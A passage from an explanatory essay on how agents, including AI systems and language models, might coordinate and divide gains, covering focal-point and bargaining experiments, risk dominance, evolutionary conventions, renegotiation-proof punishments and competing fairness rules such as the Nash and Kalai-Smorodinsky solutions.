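| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

With values of 6 and 5, more than three quarters of players claimed the nearer disc, whether or not it was worth more. Proximity still helped when the values were 8 and 3, but at 10 and 1 its effect was no longer statistically significant. It also helped in games with four or eight discs, where players could avoid claiming contested discs near the middle.

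A cue that singles out one player can have an even larger effect. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1993) used a game in which a match gave one player 600 points and the other 200. When nothing distinguished the players, pairs reached the first player's favourite outcome in 19% of cases. This rose to 62% when that player moved first, even though the partner could not see the move, and to 96% when only that player could send a non-binding message. Being the only one able to send a message seems to have been enough to settle whose favourite both expected, although in theory such a message should be of little use in a bargaining problem. If two AI agents can both send messages, neither has that advantage.

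Coordination failures in these games seem to come mainly from disagreement over who should get more. In *The Pizza Night Game* (2020), Isoni, Sugden and Zheng gave the same player the larger payoff in both equilibria, so payoffs were unequal but there was nothing to dispute. Even with payoffs of 17 and 4, pairs coordinated more often than when each player preferred a different equilibrium. An AI agent might likewise accept a small share more readily if no available agreement would give it a larger one.

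Hiding the conflict from players does not help much. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, ran games in which players knew only their own payoffs, so they could not tell whether their interests conflicted. These players claimed the nearer disc even less often than players who knew their interests conflicted. This result is discouraging for AI systems that do not know each other's goals.

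Communication helped players coordinate, but it also made the spatial cues less important. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, gave players 90 seconds to bargain while they watched each other's claims. Players rarely left money unclaimed, and among the divisions that used all of it, they tended to choose the least unequal. Nearness mattered mostly when several divisions tied as the least unequal, and it then influenced who got the larger share. Schelling was therefore only partly right that the cues that work without communication would also govern open bargaining.

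### Equal chances or equal money

Two principles of equality can compete. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets by exchanging messages and proposals before a deadline. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they failed to agree, neither won anything. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains that differences in attitudes to risk don't matter in this design, because each player has only two possible results and always does better with more tickets. Standard bargaining theories therefore predict 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are and whoever knows about them.

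Two divisions of the tickets were obvious. Fifty tickets each gave both players the same chance of winning, while 20 for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player gave both the same expected winnings, $4. Agreements clustered around 50–50 when the $5 player knew only the smaller prize, but formed two clusters, around 50–50 and 20–80, when that player knew both prizes. What the $20 player knew had much less effect on the terms.

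Information also affected how often bargaining failed. Disagreement was most common, at 33%, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and did not know that the $20 player lacked this information. The $20 player might then sincerely doubt that the other's prize was only $5, and the $5 player could not tell sincere doubt from a ploy. When players were unsure what their partners knew, better-informed $5 players demanded more and got better terms in the deals they made, but they lost enough deals to cancel the gain.

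Two focal points can lead to disagreement even between rational players. Suppose each player demands its share under one of the two principles. If the $20 player demands 50 tickets and the $5 player demands 80, there is no deal. In one equilibrium, both players choose their demands at random. The $20 player is indifferent between a certain 20 tickets and demanding 50 if the $5 player demands 80 with probability 3/5. The $5 player is indifferent between a certain 50 tickets and demanding 80 if the $20 player demands 50 with probability 3/8. Bargaining then fails in 3/5 × 3/8, or 22.5%, of cases. Roth proposed a model of this type, and according to Crawford its predictions came close to the disagreement rates in three experiments, which ranged from 8% to 33%, though a later experiment cast doubt on the model.

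In another of these experiments, Roth, Michael Malouf and Murnighan (1981) stated the prizes in chips, which players later exchanged for money at private rates. The game had the same structure as one with known money prizes, yet agreements stayed close to 50–50. Roth concludes that the effect of information is partly social, because people saw equal money as a credible demand but not equal chips. Two AI systems with unrelated goals may have no equivalent of money. They could still divide computing power or territory equally, but one might gain far more from its half than the other.

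People also used focal points selectively. When it was public knowledge that only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal the $20. Many $5 players suspected unfair treatment and complained, but most eventually accepted 50–50. Crawford's explanation is that 50–50 was the only principle both sides could apply using public information, and that the $5 players did not want to risk getting nothing.

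### Language models on the same questions

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city's set had 14 questions, such as a choice among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. One instruction was simply to pick an option, another to guess a partner's choice, and a third to coordinate with a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

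The coordination index measures how often answers match. If n players answer and m_j of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

which is the chance that two randomly drawn players chose the same option. If six of ten players choose Florida and four choose Ontario, it is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 0.47. Aharon and colleagues multiply the index by the number of options, so that random answers score about 1 and perfect agreement on one of five options scores 5.

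People coordinated much better when they tried to. Their score rose from 1.12 when picking to 1.85 when coordinating in Amsterdam, and from 1.20 to 2.18 in Nottingham. The models agreed far more than people when merely picking, but gained less from the instruction to coordinate. The score for Meta's Llama models rose from 2.02 to 2.24 on the Amsterdam questions and from 2.21 to 2.50 on the Nottingham ones. When the researchers pooled models from several families, the models remained competitive in Amsterdam, but people clearly beat them in Nottingham. (The paper is inconsistent about single families. Its text describes people as still ahead in Nottingham, which does not fit the Llama score of 2.50.)

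The models' agreement therefore seems to come more from giving similar answers by default than from working out what a partner would expect. One Nottingham question offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who tried to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. Models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored without trying to coordinate. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

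The researchers varied the reasoning effort of two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made results worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option, although the options were in random order. These models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the result may not carry over to those systems. But it fits Schelling's account, in which further steps of reasoning help only if both players stop at the same place.

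Telling the models to answer as people from Nottingham worked better. With this prompt, Llama models scored 2.66 on the Nottingham coordination task and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 2.31, both above the human score of 2.18. On the question about years, though, GPT-oss-120B with high reasoning often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

### The Bargaining Table

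Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with conflicting interests, the Bargaining Table, using data that Dor Mizrahi and colleagues (2020) had collected from students. As in the earlier disc games, players have positions on a 9 × 9 board, but here each player assigns every disc either to itself or to the other player. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value; otherwise both lose 20% of that value. Every assignment on which they agree is an equilibrium, so a game with five discs has 32 such equilibria.

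The researchers matched one player's choices with recorded choices by people. The totals below cover ten games.

| Who plays against the recorded people | Own total | People's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| The language model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| A rule that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| A rule that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

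GPT-oss-120B behaved much like the nearness rule. With no special instructions, it earned about as much for itself as the smaller GPT-oss-20B, but its human counterparts earned 32.0, compared with 18.8 for the smaller model's. When the prompt told it to maximise its own payoff, it still did not claim everything, and its average payoff fell slightly, from 28.5 to 27.3. More reasoning did not raise payoffs in this game either.

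But a greedier player could exploit the focal division. Claiming every disc earned more than following the cooperative rule, because people often conceded discs and the penalty for a dispute was only a fifth of the disc's value. If p is the chance that the other player assigns you a disc worth v, claiming it earns pv − 0.2(1 − p)v on average and giving it away earns −0.2pv, so claiming is better whenever p is above 1/7. If both players claimed everything, each would lose 20.8. In the experiments of Isoni and colleagues, ignoring the cue was riskier because both players lost everything if they contested even one disc.

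The model also played against recorded human choices, not against another model with its own goal. The results are evidence that a language model can recognise an obvious division and follow it, but a system strongly geared towards increasing its own share might have identified grabbing as the option with the higher payoff.

### When AI agents would share a focal point

Aharon and colleagues describe focal points by giving each equilibrium a salience score for each player. If both players have the same scores and one equilibrium scores highest, that equilibrium stands out to both. If player A finds equilibrium X much more salient than equilibrium Y and player B finds the opposite, they have no common focal point, however capable they are.

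Copies of one model are the most likely to have similar scores. Aharon and colleagues found that using models from the same family substantially improved coordination, because their answers varied less. Models from different developers are also trained on overlapping human text, so they have probably all learned that people favour equal splits and round numbers. But the problem also needs to be presented to the agents in the same way. Two copies that both choose the first option on a list will match only if their lists are in the same order, and the order may differ if two companies describe the negotiation to their agents separately.

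Different kinds of player can lack a shared focal point even when each kind would find one alone. When Aharon and colleagues mixed human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B on the coordination task, the score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Models trained on different data or towards different ideas of fairness could have the same problem. Cultural differences have a similar effect among people. In an experiment by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing (2014), Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a cue towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more to a cue towards an equal one.

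A shared background is also less useful when the agents favour different divisions. Two copies of a model serving different owners would both recognise 50–50 and 20–80 as natural divisions of Roth and Murnighan's lottery tickets, and each could argue for the one that favoured its owner. Training both on a formal fairness rule would help only if it were the same rule. Common training data should therefore help most when the gains are nearly symmetric and one division clearly stands out. When several divisions are plausible and a lot depends on the choice, common training data may only make each agent better at predicting the other's demands.

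## Selection by risk, learning and precedent

Players who share no sense of which equilibrium stands out may still have a reason to choose one. It may be safer when they are unsure what the others will do, or they may have learned from earlier encounters to expect it. Safety and past experience explain much about whether players cooperate, but less about how they divide the gains.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

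In a stag hunt game, players do best if they all join a shared effort, but anyone who joins alone gets nothing. Suppose A and B can each put their computing power into a joint project or work alone.

| | B joins | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both players join and one in which both work alone. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to compare such equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every other equilibrium is worse for some player and better for none. Joining is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 4 instead of 3. In a symmetric game with two options, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either option. With such a partner, joining brings 2 on average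 and working alone brings 3, so working alone is risk-dominant. A should join only if it thinks the chance that B will join is at least 3/4.

Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the two criteria conflict, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and favoured risk dominance.

Payoff dominance can rule out wasteful equilibria, but it cannot settle a dispute over shares, because the players rank the efficient equilibria differently. If plan X gives A 3 and B 2, and plan Y gives A 2 and B 3, neither plan is better for both. The same is true of any two outcomes on the Pareto frontier.

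Risk dominance sometimes selects an equilibrium. In asymmetric games with two options, one multiplies what each player would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. X and Y tie, because the product is 3 × 2 for X and 2 × 3 for Y. They also tie in the lopsided version, in which X pays 4 and 1 and Y pays 2 each, because both products are 4. If X paid A 5, X would be risk-dominant, although B would get only 1. To pick X, A would then need a 2/7 chance that B would pick it, and B would need a 2/3 chance that A would. These probabilities add up to slightly less than the total of the 5/7 and 1/3 that Y requires.

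This comparison works without a common unit of payoff, because multiplying all of A's payoffs by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. But A and B need to know each other's payoffs, and B would have to accept a criterion that works against it.

### Doubt about the partner in repeated games

The repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if A and B choose only between grim trigger and permanent defection. With δ at 0.9, their average payoffs are:

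| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| **A always defects** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Grim trigger is A's better choice if A thinks there is at least a 6% chance that B will play it too. The less patient the players are, the more confident they need to be. At δ = 0.6 they need to be at least 50% confident, and at δ = 0.5 they need to be certain. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5, but it is risk-dominant only when δ is at least 0.6.

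Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the general formula. Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector, both divided by the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperation is risk-dominant if

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

For A and B, g is 1 and ℓ is 1/2. The earlier threshold for grim trigger, g/(1 + g) in this notation, leaves out ℓ because it applies when each player is sure that the other is playing grim trigger.

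The survey pools data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. Participants played several repeated prisoner's dilemmas of random length, usually changing partners between games. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round.

| Repeated game | Cooperation not risk-dominant | Cooperation risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 54% |
| Seventh | 16% | 56% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 63% |

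When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, participants cooperated about as rarely as people do in a single round. Even when cooperation was risk-dominant, its rate varied with the payoffs. With δ at 0.875, 86% cooperated in the seventh game under one set of payoffs and only about a third under two others. Rates were high only when a small chance of meeting a cooperator made cooperating worthwhile.

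Participants' experience with one partner also affected how they played with the next. Someone whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to do the same in the next game. A previous game of 15 rounds instead of five added another six points. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that if people's initial beliefs are close to the threshold, early luck could lead to very different habits later.

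These experiments mostly test whether people cooperate, because equal cooperation is the obvious way to share in a symmetric game. In one exception, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel changed the payoffs partway through so that players could sustain turn-taking but not steady mutual cooperation. Cooperation fell quickly, and players showed only some signs of taking turns. Risk dominance may also be a poorer guide when players can talk first. Andres (2024) proposes a different threshold of patience for that case in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory.

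### Conventions that are hard to dislodge

A population can reach the risk-dominant equilibrium through learning, without anyone calculating it. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population in which successful strategies spread but players occasionally switch at random.

Suppose 100 agents repeatedly play the stag hunt with one another. If all of them join, about 25 must switch by mistake at the same time before working alone becomes the better choice, whereas if all of them work alone, about 75 must do so before joining becomes better. When each agent errs with a small probability ε, the chance of the first shift is roughly proportional to ε²⁵ and that of the second to ε⁷⁵. As ε shrinks, the second shift becomes ever rarer relative to the first, so the population spends nearly all its time working alone, although everyone would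 be better off if all joined. Game theorists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as errors become extremely rare.

Stochastic stability describes long-run behavior, which can take a very long time to emerge. If each agent errs 1% of the time, a population in which everyone joins would take about 10²⁷ rounds to produce 25 simultaneous errors. Until then it would keep the convention it reached first, so an observer would see the effect of precedent rather than of stochastic stability.

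Other assumptions about learning can shorten the wait or change the result. If players adjust noisily, a single mistake can start a drift from one convention to another, though not always towards the risk-dominant one. Players who imitate whoever did best may end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The result can also change if mistakes are more common under one convention than the other.

### Young's model of bargaining

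The economist Peyton Young used the same approach to study shares. Young (1993), in *An evolutionary model of bargaining*, has two populations, which one can picture as landlords and tenants. In each round, one member of each population bargains over a fixed surplus as follows:

1. Each player looks at a random sample of demands that the other population made in recent rounds.
2. Each makes the demand that would have earned the most on average against that sample.
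3. Occasionally, a player makes some other demand by mistake.
4. If the two demands fit within the surplus, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose the surplus is 100 and landlords have come to demand 70 and tenants 30. Everyone's sample then contains only these demands, so everyone repeats them. Any other division could persist in the same way, but some are easier to dislodge.

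If a fraction f of a landlord's sample consists of tenants who mistakenly demanded 31, demanding 70 earns 70(1 − f) on average, while demanding 69 earns 69 for certain. The landlord therefore lowers its demand to 69 once f exceeds 1/70, or 1.4%. A tenant lowers its demand to 29 only once landlords who demanded 71 make up more than 1/30, or 3.3%, of its sample. The player with the larger share lowers its demand more readily because it has more to lose from a failed deal. At 50–50, both thresholds are 2%. Any other division gives one side a lower threshold, so an equal split is the hardest to dislodge.

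More generally, let u(x) and v(1 − x) be the landlord's and tenant's gains over disagreement when the landlord gets a share x and the tenant gets the rest. For small concessions, their thresholds are proportional to u′(x)/u(x) and v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x). If neither values an extra unit more than the one before, the first ratio falls as x grows and the second rises. The smaller ratio is therefore highest where the two are equal. This division also maximises the product u(x)v(1 − x), which makes it the Nash bargaining solution. Young's long-run convention approaches it as mistakes become rarer and the units of demand smaller.

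Information also affects the shares. If landlords sample twice as many past bargains as tenants, it takes twice as many mistaken demands to make up a given fraction of their sample. If payoffs are proportional to shares, landlords then get about two thirds under the long-run convention.

The model assumes that players face the same bargain repeatedly, draw on a common record, ignore how their own demands affect the future and make mistakes at random. Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003), in *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, show that two versions of best-reply learning lead to different conditions for stability. The kind of mistake also matters in a related game, where players propose complete contracts and get nothing unless the proposals match. Random mistakes in this game lead to a different solution from Nash's, but the Nash solution returns if players stray only towards contracts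 they would prefer. The population that more often strays in this way then gets better terms.

### Punishments that both sides would cancel

Players who can talk can renegotiate after one of them defects. If B defects under grim trigger, both players are supposed to get 1 in every later round. B could instead propose returning to 3 each, and A would gain by agreeing. But if B expects A to agree, the threat of punishment no longer deters B from defecting.

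In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) look for equilibria whose punishments the players would not jointly cancel. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the continuations it prescribes after different histories is better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails this test because permanent cooperation is better for both players than permanent defection.

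A punishment can be credible if it benefits the punisher. Suppose that if B defects, it must cooperate in the next round while A defects, after which both cooperate again. A gets 5 in the punishment round, so it has no reason to skip it. B gains 2 by defecting and loses 3 a round later, which deters it if δ is at least 2/3. B accepts the punishment because resisting would earn it 1 now but delay the return to 3.

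Farrell and Maskin show that in the prisoner's dilemma, if the players are patient enough, this requirement allows every feasible pair of payoffs above the minmax levels, including 4 for A and 1.5 for B. Their stronger version also excludes an equilibrium if, after some history, another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would be better for both players. This removes the wasteful equilibria but leaves every division on the Pareto frontier that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs.

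The range is narrower in some other games. When two firms choose how much to produce, the weak version allows either to take between 1/9 and 8/9 of the largest possible joint profit, and the strong version between 1/4 and 3/4. When they compete on price, the weak version requires each firm to get at least about 32% in an efficient division, and if the firms are very patient, no equilibrium meets the strong version. These limits can depend on details of the model. *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) shows that if prices move in discrete steps, the weak version rules out no relevant outcome.

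Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost every two-player game has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium when players are patient enough. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistaken step in Farrell and Maskin's main proof but showed that their sufficient conditions still hold. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit games with three or more players, since some players could renegotiate without the others.

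Experimental support is weak. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, the theory predicted that participants would choose a partly cooperative option, but they preferred to cooperate fully or defect.

### What AI agents bring to an encounter

Copies of one AI model, or agents trained together, most closely resemble the populations in these game-theoretic models. Training can give them many rounds of play, with random exploration taking the place of mistakes, and whatever convention they settle on becomes part of their behaviour. They may then agree on shares immediately. But the convention could be the first one they reached, and it need not be fair or stochastically stable.

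Separately trained agents can each learn a convention that works with their past partners but fails with each other. Suppose A's past partners accepted 30 while A took 70, and B's accepted 40 while B took 60. Together they demand 130 and get nothing. If A follows Young's rule, it compares the 70(1 − f) it expects from demanding 70 with the 40 that B would leave it, where f is now the share of its sample that consists of demands like B's. It concedes only when f exceeds 3/7, which takes nine failures in a sample of 20 past bargains. B would hold out even longer, because conceding would leave it with 30. The further apart two conventions are, the more failed bargains it takes to reconcile them, and agents that meet only once, in a high-stakes bargain, have no chance to learn from failure.

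Agents that meet different partners could build shared precedents if they can see how each agent has behaved. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari in which groups of four had this information. When participants met a new partner in the second round, 89% cooperated if that partner had cooperated with someone else in the first round, and 62% cooperated if the partner had defected. In other experiments with anonymous, changing partners, cooperation was usually no more common than in one-round games unless the group was small and the payoffs favourable. A public record would also give a far-sighted agent a reason to hold out, because its demand might set the terms of later bargains. The agents in Young's model never consider this effect.

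Risk dominance requires no shared history, so it could in principle guide two agents that have never met. They would still need to know each other's payoffs, which is difficult if their goals are hidden. The laboratory results suggest that when cooperating alone would be disastrous (ℓ is large), players would rarely cooperate unless they were very confident that the other would too. Copies of the same agent may have that confidence, but independently built agents would need another reason for it.

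## Rival rules for a fair division

Two agents with no shared history could agree on shares if both applied the same principle of fairness. Economists have proposed several such principles, but these often lead to different divisions, so two agents that want only what they consider fair can still fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

### Four rules

Let u_A and u_B be the players' payoffs under an agreement, and d_A and d_B their payoffs at the disagreement point. Let b_A and b_B be the highest payoffs A and B could each get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point.

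- The Nash rule maximises (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B), the product of the two gains.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the efficient outcome at which (u_A − d_A)/(b_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B)/(b_B − d_B), so each player gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.
- The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, u_A − d_A and u_B − d_B.
- The utilitarian rule maximises the total, u_A + u_B.

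In the asymmetric version of the X-or-Y game, plan X gives A 4 and B 1, plan Y gives each 2, and a mismatch gives both 0. If A and B can also toss a coin they both see, the efficient outcomes form a line from (4, 1) to (2, 2), where u_B = 3 − u_A/2.

The utilitarian rule picks X, which gives a total payoff of 5 against 4 for Y. The egalitarian rule picks Y, because B gets less than 2 everywhere else on the line. The Nash product is u_A(3 − u_A/2), which is largest when u_A is 3. A fair coin flip between X and Y achieves this, giving A 3 and B 1.5 on average. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks the same point. It sets payoffs in proportion to the most each player could get, which is 4 for A and 2 for B, and (3, 1.5) is the only point on the line where A gets twice as much as B. Without a coin, X and Y are tied under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. The Nash product is 4 for both plans,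 and each plan gives one player its best payoff and the other player half of its best.

### The axioms that separate them

All four rules are efficient, and all are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names makes no difference. Nash proved in 1950 that only his rule also satisfies scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) uses these axioms as a standard for negotiating software.

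A rule is scale invariant if its recommendation doesn't depend on the units used to measure each player's payoffs. Suppose we triple all of B's payoffs, so that X pays 4 and 3 and Y pays 2 and 6. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still recommend the fair coin, but the utilitarian rule now picks Y, and the egalitarian rule picks a lottery with an 80% chance of X. Two AI systems with unrelated goals would have to agree on a common unit before using either of these last two rules. Each would also have a reason to misreport its payoffs, since exaggerating them helps under the utilitarian rule and understating them helps under the egalitarian one.

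Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an option a rule doesn't select not change the rule's choice. Suppose A and B can also choose a plan Z, which pays A nothing and B 3. The line of efficient outcomes now extends to (0, 3), but three of the rules still select the same outcome. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves from (3, 1.5) to (2.4, 1.8) because B's best possible payoff has risen from 2 to 3, so B gains from the addition of Z even though nobody will carry it out.

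The Nash rule has a drawback too, because an improvement in B's options can make B worse off. If X paid B 1.4 instead of 1, the Nash rule would recommend X outright, and B's payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1.4. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, B's payoff would rise to about 1.63. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed their rule in 1975 with a monotonicity axiom that excludes such losses.

| Rule | Choice in the game | Scale-invariant | Ignores options it doesn't select | Better options never hurt anyone |
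|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (3, 1.5) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (3, 1.5) | Yes | No | In part |
| Egalitarian | (2, 2) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian | (4, 1) | No | Yes | No |

Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule fully satisfies the last property, but plan Z is a counterexample, since A's payoff falls from 3 to 2.4 when the plan becomes available. The rule only guarantees that B doesn't lose when B's options improve and A's best payoff stays the same.

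### Threats and the disagreement point

Three of the rules measure gains from the disagreement point, so a player can improve its share by changing what would happen if talks failed. Suppose A builds a device that would lower A's payoff by 0.2 and B's by 0.5 if they reached no agreement. The Nash rule then gives A 3.4 and B 1.3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky division changes less, to about 3.09 and 1.46, and the egalitarian division changes to 2.2 and 1.9. A gains under all three rules, even though the device would hurt A too and A never uses it if they agree. The device does not change the utilitarian division.

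Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to such threats. In his model, each player first commits to what it will do if bargaining fails, and the two then bargain with the resulting payoffs, d_A and d_B, as their fallback. If they are dividing a sum S of money, and each values money in proportion to the amount, A gets (S + d_A − d_B)/2. A threat that would cost A 10 and B 30 therefore raises A's share by 10. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave a stronger justification for Nash's solution and extended it to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

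A rule that responds to threats gives agents a reason to invest in ways of hurting each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the same feature in related solutions, in which each coalition tries to maximise its own payoff minus the opposing coalition's.

ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) values, introduced in 2022, are meant to weaken this incentive. In the calculation, the players move in a random order, and whoever moves first extracts as much as it can from others who simply pursue their own payoffs. A player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the possible orders. In the X-or-Y game, the values are 3 for A and 1.5 for B. A's device doesn't change them, because A could still demand at most 4 and B at most 2. In other games, a threat that applies only if the victim refuses a demand can still benefit the threatener, but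 the gain depends on what the threatener gets out of the threat, not on how much harm it could do. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE points, which leaves the players with a smaller dispute over which to choose.

### Agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues classify games by how much normative disagreement they allow. They find none in the prisoner's dilemma, where equal cooperation stands out, in pure coordination games, or in symmetric bargaining problems, where every impartial rule selects the same fair coin flip. Reasonable rules conflict only in asymmetric bargaining problems, and even there they all exclude some outcomes. If one equilibrium gives payoffs of (15, 10) and another gives (1, 11), no impartial rule selects the second, because in the first the better-off player gets 15 rather than 11 and the worse-off player gets 10 rather than 1.

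To test the idea, Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents on four games. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, players on a grid do best overall if each collects only coins of its own colour. The other two, the repeated X-or-Y game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) and a new coin game, are asymmetric bargaining problems. In the new coin game, both players must step on some coins together to collect them. Always collecting these coins gives the highest total payoff but favours one player, so a rule that penalises inequality lets the other player sometimes take a coin for itself.

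Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat in which they learned to play the outcome that scored highest under a given rule and punished a partner who seemed to defect from it. Others used LOLA, in which each learner takes account of how its partner is learning. LOLA has no explicit rule of fairness.

The researchers compared self-play, in which agents that trained together play each other, with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs meet. Cooperation usually survived cross-play in the two games with an obvious way to cooperate. In the bargaining problems, cooperation fell slightly between agents with the same rule and sharply between agents with different rules. LOLA agents also had trouble in cross-play in the X-or-Y game, because separate runs had settled on different efficient outcomes. Normative disagreement can therefore arise even if no developer chooses a rule.

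Stastny and colleagues then gave some tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable rules. Such an agent, which they call norm-adaptive, starts with one rule. If its partner seems to be following a different rule from its set, it picks again at random. It punishes only what it still regards as defection. The table gives scores for the new coin game, where 0 is a complete breakdown and 1 is the best possible result under one of the rules.

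| First agent's rule | Partner utilitarian | Partner inequality-averse | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of 0.12 comes from agents that mistook each other's idea of fairness for cheating. Making either agent flexible removed most of the loss. When the mismatch was reversed, the score was 0.92, probably because each agent then followed the rule that favoured its partner. If so, different principles do the most damage when each agent holds the one that favours itself.

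The results are limited because the agents were small networks that knew each other's payoffs, and the researchers supplied the acceptable rules by hand. They also discarded some runs of the X-or-Y game in which agents meant to be utilitarian had learned the egalitarian outcome.

### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent, which accepts either rule, is easy to exploit because it ends up following the rule of any partner that accepts only one. In the X-or-Y game, flexibility and insistence have these payoffs, ignoring the rounds lost while flexible agents search for a match.

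| | B is flexible | B insists on Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A insists on X** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A and B each do better by insisting if the other is flexible, but they get nothing if both insist. Choosing how flexible to be is therefore another bargaining problem, with one equilibrium in which A insists and B gives way and another in which the roles are reversed.

Better communication can't remove this tradeoff. Suppose that A's policy is part of an equilibrium in which both choose X, and B's is part of one in which both choose Y. When they meet, A can't get more than the 2 it gets in the Y equilibrium, or it could have profited by deviating from that equilibrium. Likewise, B can't get more than the 1 it gets in the X equilibrium. So they get at most (2, 1), which is worse for both than the fair coin. Stastny and colleagues prove that some policies do far worse,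 because each side eventually punishes the other for breaking its rule.

### What later work adds

More recent research has mostly moved to language models and more complicated settings. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) presents a benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy, in which players gain by demilitarising. In a simplified version, two players border the same neutral province. Each player has an efficient equilibrium in which it gets the province, and prefers that one. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) lists different notions of fairness as an obstacle to cooperation. Even agents that refuse to compare one agent's payoffs with another's could disagree if one uses the Nash rule and the other the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. If X pays B 1.4, they would disagree about whether A should get 4 or 3.25.

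*Fairness over Equality* (2026) finds that learning agents that dislike inequality may mistake a difference in roles for unfairness and penalise a partner that is cooperating fully. The paper proposes measuring each agent's reward relative to that agent's own range before comparing agents, much as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does.

Language models often default to equal division. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents asked for identical quantities of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, with rates from 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9% for Sonnet 4.5. Nearly half of those rounds had inefficient results because the agents' projects had different needs. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that models negotiating over 160 tasks reached agreement easily, but only 8.5% of Claude's results and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both efficient and reasonably even. A shared tendency to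 split equally may therefore prevent some disputes but leave gains unclaimed.

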